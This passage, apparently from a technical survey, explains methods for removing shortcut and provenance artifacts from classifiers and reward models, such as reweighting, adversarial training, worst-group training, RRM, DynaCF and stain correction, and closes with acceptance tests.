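After weighting, 22.5 percent of patients at both hospitals are ill, and the source-only baseline falls from an AUC of 0.75 to 0.5. However, 50 people now account for half the weight of the ill patients. The 450 ill patients provide only as much statistical information as about 178 equally weighted ones, and a large network may memorise the 50. Subsampling, which discards examples until the groups are equal, is simpler but wastes more data. Here it would keep 50 patients from each group, or 200 of the 2,000.

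If hospital B had no ill patients, reweighting could not remove the link between hospital and illness, because no weight can turn zero patients into 225.

The same calculation works for preference pairs. If generator A beats generator B in 900 pairs and loses in 100, weighting A's wins by 0.56 and B's by 5 gives each model about 500 weighted wins. If A always wins, B has no wins to weight. Balancing also removes any evidence in the data that A writes better answers on average.

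### Adding or deleting the artifact

Developers can also change the artifact without changing the number of examples. They can add it to every class, as with the PerTh watermark, but only if they have a way to reproduce it.

Deleting an artifact requires knowing where it is. A copyright tag sits in one corner, but a laboratory's staining colours affect a whole slide. Deletion can also leave its own trace, like the filled-in patches in the fake videos, unless every class gets the same edit.

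### Training against the shortcut

Adversarial removal tries to make the source unrecognisable inside the network. A feature extractor f turns each input into a list of numbers, from which one classifier, g, predicts the label and another, d, predicts the source. The training objective is

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{d}\;\big[L_{\text{label}}(f,g) - \lambda\,L_{\text{source}}(f,d)\big]$$

where each L is a prediction error and λ sets how much hiding the source matters. The source classifier learns to recognise the source, while the feature extractor learns to defeat it without losing the label. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, methods of this type generally need source labels and suit only the task they were trained on.

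Training a network to defeat a source classifier can also remove real evidence. In the two-hospital example, a perfect test for the illness would identify the hospital 67.5 percent of the time, so the network would have to discard some information about the illness to push the source classifier down to 50 percent. Using a separate source classifier within each class avoids this, provided every hospital has both classes. After training, a new source classifier must also be trained on the features, because the original may have failed only because it was weak.

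Worst-group training leaves the features alone and changes which errors count. It divides the examples into groups by class and artifact, such as dogs with a watermark and dogs without, and minimises the average error of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\text{group}}\;L_{\text{group}}(\theta)$$

A model that identifies dogs by a watermark does badly on dogs without one, so this method concentrates training on those images. It cannot make up for combinations missing from the training data, because a group with no examples has no error to minimise.

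### Repairing the finished model

In last-layer retraining, developers refit only a trained network's final layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction. They use a small labelled dataset in which artifact and class are unrelated. This takes little computing, but it can only reweight features the network already has.

Some repairs edit the model without further training. One is to remove an activation direction, as described earlier for reward models. *HARVE* (2026) edits the reward model's output weights instead. If the score is the weighted sum w · h of the last-layer activations h, and p is a direction of length 1, the two edits give the same score:

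$$\big(w - (p \cdot w)\,p\big)\cdot h \;=\; w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big)$$

The weights need to be edited only once, whereas the activations must be edited again for every answer. HARVE uses a small number of paired good and manipulated answers to find several directions, which it removes at once. The paper reports improved robustness across eight reward models.

### When removing one cue strengthens another

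Most tests of these remedies use data with a single shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, 95 percent of urban cars have an urban background and 95 percent have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as country roads, and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates.

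The table shows accuracy in percent, calculated from the drops they report. "Labels used" means the cues whose presence the method was told about.

| Method | Labels used | Usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Worst-group training | Background | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
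| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Worst-group training | Both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |

With labels for the background only, all three methods did better on unusual backgrounds and worse on unusual objects. With labels for the object only, the reverse happened, and subsampling's accuracy on unusual backgrounds fell to 32.9 percent.

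This happens because, once subsampling has balanced the backgrounds, half the pictures have an unusual background, but the object still matches the car in 95 percent of those pictures. The object is now the best easy cue. Even so, all three methods improved on the hardest pictures, where both cues were unusual, so a partial remedy was better than none for those pictures.

Labels for both cues helped much more on those pictures, but using them had drawbacks. Subsampling to make all eight combinations of car, background and object equally common leaves only about 1 percent of the training pictures, which probably explains its poor overall accuracy. The table also shows why judging a remedy by the gap between usual and unusual examples is risky. With worst-group training on both labels, accuracy on pictures with unusual backgrounds fell from 82.3 to 80.7 percent, yet the gap shrank from 15.3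 to 10.9 points because accuracy on the usual mix fell even more.

Li and colleagues also found a provenance artifact in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark with the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation picture, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent overall but rose by 40 percentage points on cartons. The average probability the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the overall drop probably came from the watermark disturbing the picture in other ways.

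They then retrained the network's last layer with pictures altered to discourage particular shortcuts. Altering textures made the network less dependent on texture, but the watermark's boost to carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so 6 points is three pictures. The UrbanCars results are much clearer.

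Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, plus a classifier that decides how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, its accuracy was 96.7 percent on the usual mix and 90.8 percent when both cues were unusual. It doesn't need each picture's shortcuts to be labeled, but someone has to know every shortcut in advance and be able to alter it.

A similar substitution appeared later in a language model: when Lamparth and colleagues penalised long answers, the model became more confident and less accurate. Researchers who remove an artifact therefore know little about the model until they check what it uses instead.

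### Two remedies for reward models

Preference data contain too many possible artifacts to label one by one. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) offered an early remedy that doesn't require listing them. They treat an artifact as anything that helps an answer win regardless of the prompt, and add training pairs that include answers borrowed from other prompts. They label an answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as tied.

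Suppose 10 percent of the chosen answers in the original pairs, and none of the rejected ones, open with "Sure, here is the response:", so the opening always marks the winner. For each original pair, the method can create eight more in which an answer to the prompt beats one borrowed from another prompt. Raters originally chose half the winners and half the losers in these new pairs, so the opening appears in 5 percent of each. Over all nine pairs, it appears in 5.6 percent of winners and 4.4 percent of losers, which reduces the gap from 10 percentage points to about 1.

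Even with the added pairs, a reward model could learn to reward the opening only in answers that fit the prompt. That rule agrees with every original and added label, so the paper's proof does not fully establish that the added pairs remove the artifact's influence. The experiments are better evidence. Liu and colleagues planted this opening in 10 percent of chosen answers and trained reward models with and without the added pairs. When the reward models picked the best of 8 or 64 answers, the one trained with the added pairs was less likely to pick answers with the opening.

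Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, change the weights of the original pairs instead. During training, their method repeatedly does the following:

1. Take edited copies of the chosen answer, made in advance by fixed rules that remove headings, repetition or polished phrases. In maths and code, the edits must keep every number.
2. Score the original and edited answers with the current reward model, and measure how much the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one changes. Add a penalty if an edit reverses the preference.
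3. Call the result s, and give the pair a weight of 1 − s, but never less than 0.1.

If removing the headings cuts the chosen answer's lead from 1.0 to 0.6 points, s is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. The edited answers serve only to set the weights. Training on them as extra pairs gave worse results.

The table compares each method with ordinary training on the same preference dataset. In RM-Bench's "hard" pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

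| Method and base model | Benchmark | Ordinary training | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, Gemma 2 9B | RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| | RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| | RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| DynaCF, Qwen3 4B | RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| | RM-Bench, hard pairs | 41.3% | 50.0% |
| | RewardBench 2, overall | 63.5% | 66.1% |
| DynaCF, Qwen3 8B | RM-Bench, overall | 72.2% | 74.2% |
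| | RM-Bench, hard pairs | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| | RewardBench 2, overall | 67.9% | 68.0% |

RRM also improved the language models trained with it. In length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4, a model trained with DPO on RRM's choices won 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.5 percent for one trained on the ordinary reward model's choices. ODIN, an older method that corrects only for length, reached 48.3 percent and did slightly better than RRM on a second benchmark, so much of RRM's benefit may come from correcting for length. Part of the gain could also come from longer training, since RRM trained on 2.4 million pairs and the ordinary reward model on 700,000.

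DynaCF adds about 12 percent overhead to training. Lower weights alone do not explain its gains, because using weights calculated once before training reduced the 4B model's RM-Bench score to 66.4 percent, below its score with ordinary training. Even with DynaCF, the 4B model does no better than guessing on the hard pairs. The paper compares DynaCF with public reward models trained on other data, but not with RRM, so it is unclear whether DynaCF or RRM works better.

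*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found RRM's borrowed answers effective, but Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, consider them too coarse. Their method uses a language model to raise or lower one real quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, so that the reward model also learns which qualities should matter. They report gains of up to 5.4 percent in average accuracy on RewardBench.

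The RRM and DynaCF experiments did not test whether a reward model still favoured a particular generator. DynaCF's editing rules would miss much of a generator's style, such as its word choice.

### Three remedies for tissue slides

Pathology offers a fuller comparison of remedies, although no single study covers all of them. Stain normalisation adjusts every slide's colours towards a common standard. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) tested this on lymph node slides from Camelyon16 while strengthening the link between hospital and tissue class in training. Under the strongest link, classifiers built on several foundation models had an AUC near zero even after normalisation with the Reinhard method. They ranked almost every pair of slides the wrong way round, which suggests that they were still recognising the hospital. The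 Macenko method worked better.

Batch correction adjusts the embeddings instead of the images. ComBat, a common version, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the numbers in an embedding, then reverses those changes. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* with six foundation models, four datasets and two ways of combining patches into a prediction for a whole slide, 48 set-ups in all. Each dataset had two hospitals and two classes. They trained classifiers at five strengths of the link between hospital and class, tested them on slides where the two were not linked, and used the area under the accuracy curve as an overall score.

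ComBat lowered this score in 34 of the 48 set-ups, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.6 points. It raised the score in 9 of 12 set-ups on Camelyon16, once by 7.8 points, but lowered it in 11 of 12 on a breast cancer dataset, once by 8.5 points. The score combines accuracy with resistance to the shortcut, so a drop could mean that either or both got worse. Carretero and colleagues suggest that the correction may discard information about the disease.

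Suppose, for example, that a feature is 1 for tumours and 0 for normal tissue, and that tumours make up 80 percent of slides at hospital A and 20 percent at hospital B. The feature then averages 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B. Subtracting each hospital's average gives tumours a value of 0.2 at A and 0.8 at B, so tumours that had the same value at both hospitals now differ. ComBat is meant to preserve biological differences, but no correction can separate them from the hospital's effect when each hospital supplies only one class.

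Fine-tuning changes the foundation model itself. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and measured both their robustness, using PathoROB's index, and their performance on ordinary tasks. The table shows results for six of the models and the average of all ten, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Robustness Index | Predicting gene activity (correlation) | Whole-slide tasks (average score) |
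|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.395 → 0.417 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 → 0.91 | 0.414 → 0.429 | 55.6 → 57.3 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.420 → 0.418 | 54.0 → 55.8 |
| H0-mini | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.396 → 0.408 | 56.7 → 56.9 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 0.375 → 0.394 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Phikon | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.366 → 0.383 | 53.3 → 55.0 |
| Average of ten | 0.72 → 0.87 | 0.398 → 0.411 | 54.9 → 56.6 |

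Robustness rose for every model, and task performance mostly rose too, but only modestly. Task scores rose by about 3 percent, and the paper's headline improvement of 43 percent is the average reduction in a sum of ranks among 20 models. On a third set of tasks, which classify or outline tissue in small patches, eight models improved, one stayed level and H0-mini got slightly worse. Phikon's index on the Camelyon slides rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, so its embeddings of those slides still group patches mainly by hospital.

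Filiot and colleagues do not describe their training method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* gives a complete recipe, called SPECTRA. It uses a public dataset in which the same 16,278 tissue locations appear under 91 combinations of scanner and stain. At each step, the method takes pictures of 900 locations under two combinations. For each picture from one combination, the model has to find the same location among the 900 pictures from the other. All the candidates share a scanner and a stain, so recognising either is no help. The basic loss for location i is

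$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where s is the similarity between two embeddings and τ, set to 0.07, controls how sharply the loss separates the right match from the others. SPECTRA also adjusts the weight of candidates from the same type of tissue.

The recipe needs no diagnoses or hospital labels and trains less than 5 percent as many parameters as the original model has. It raised the Robustness Index of seven foundation models from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. Average scores for predicting gene activity and for 38 slide-classification tasks improved for every model, although several models' confidence estimates became less accurate. The developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so the gain in the index may be slightly overstated. They did not use the task scores for that decision.

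Fine-tuning has the best results of the three remedies, but the comparison is indirect because Filiot and colleagues did not test stain normalisation or batch correction. They also acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well a diagnostic classifier performs when the laboratory changes. Repeating the experiment with ComBat on fine-tuned models would show whether those models rely less on the shortcut.

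### Removing the source or supplying it

Filiot and colleagues argue that differences between scanners and stains are mostly noise, because removing them did not hurt performance on other tasks. This is plausible for scanners but less so for hospitals or generators, whose identity can carry real information.

The earlier pneumonia example shows how invariance can be a drawback. The disease rate was 30 percent at the first hospital and 3 percent at the second. For a patient with a certain shadow on the X-ray, a doctor who knew the hospital would estimate a 68 percent chance of pneumonia at the first and 13 percent at the second. If the hospitals had equal numbers of patients, a model that ignored the hospital would use the average rate of 16.5 percent and estimate about 50 percent for both patients. It would underestimate the risk at the first hospital and overestimate it at the second.

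Giving the model the hospital as an explicit input fixes this, but the input then needs a sensible value wherever the model is used, and a new hospital has no learned value. Omitting the hospital tag from some training examples, as with source tags on web text, teaches the model to work without it.

Often it is better to remove the source from the image and supply the relevant fact about it separately. A model that ignores the hospital gives a probability based on the average disease rate, which a user can convert to the local rate:

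$$\text{local odds} = \text{model's odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of disease at this hospital}}{\text{odds of disease in training}}$$

For the first hospital, multiplying the model's odds of 0.99 by 2.17 gives odds of 2.14, or a probability of 68 percent. The formula also works for a new hospital if its disease rate is known and the disease looks the same there. It does not depend on metal tokens or scanner noise.

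Reward models allow a similar division. Training can give each generator g a bonus b that absorbs its average advantage:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + b_{g_1} - b_{g_2}\big)$$

Here σ converts the total lead into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Developers then drop the bonuses and use only r. AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, treats length this way by including it in the regression that predicts which answer wins. But the bonus may also absorb real quality that all of a generator's answers share. If one generator wins every pair, the bonus can explain every label and r need not learn anything.

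Supplying the source as an input makes sense when users will know the source, its meaning will stay the same, and relying on it is legitimate. For example, a model that serves known raters can take the rater's identity as an input. Removing the trace of the source is better when the model will handle data from new sources, or when anyone can copy the trace, as with a watermark or a stock phrase. If each source has only one class, supplying the source would give the model the label.

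### Acceptance tests

Developers should decide what scores will count as success before they train the repaired model, because afterwards it is tempting to accept any result. Each test should compare the repaired model with the original and, where possible, with a control trained on data without the artifact. Training each model several times shows how much the scores vary by chance.

1. **Paired edits.** Add and remove the artifact in new examples from every class. The average effect should be no larger than in the control. Include variants that the repair did not use, such as a different watermark.
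2. **Held-out sources.** Test on sources that played no part in training, in the repair or in the choice of settings. A benchmark that decided when to stop training does not count.
3. **Task accuracy.** Report accuracy for every combination of class and source that has enough examples, since a smaller gap can hide a loss on both sides.
4. **Substitute cues.** Repeat the paired edits with other known cues, such as length, formatting or stated confidence. Then examine the mistakes that only the repaired model makes. If many share a source, a date or a phrase, the model may have found a new shortcut.

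If the effect of the edits disappears but accuracy on held-out sources does not improve, the model may have switched to another trace, or the new sources may just be harder. A control that does equally badly suggests that the sources are harder, while one that does clearly better is a reason to keep looking for substitute cues. A repair can also pass every test for the shortcut and still reduce accuracy too much. If the sources are stable and known, it may then be safer to keep the original model and use it only on those sources.
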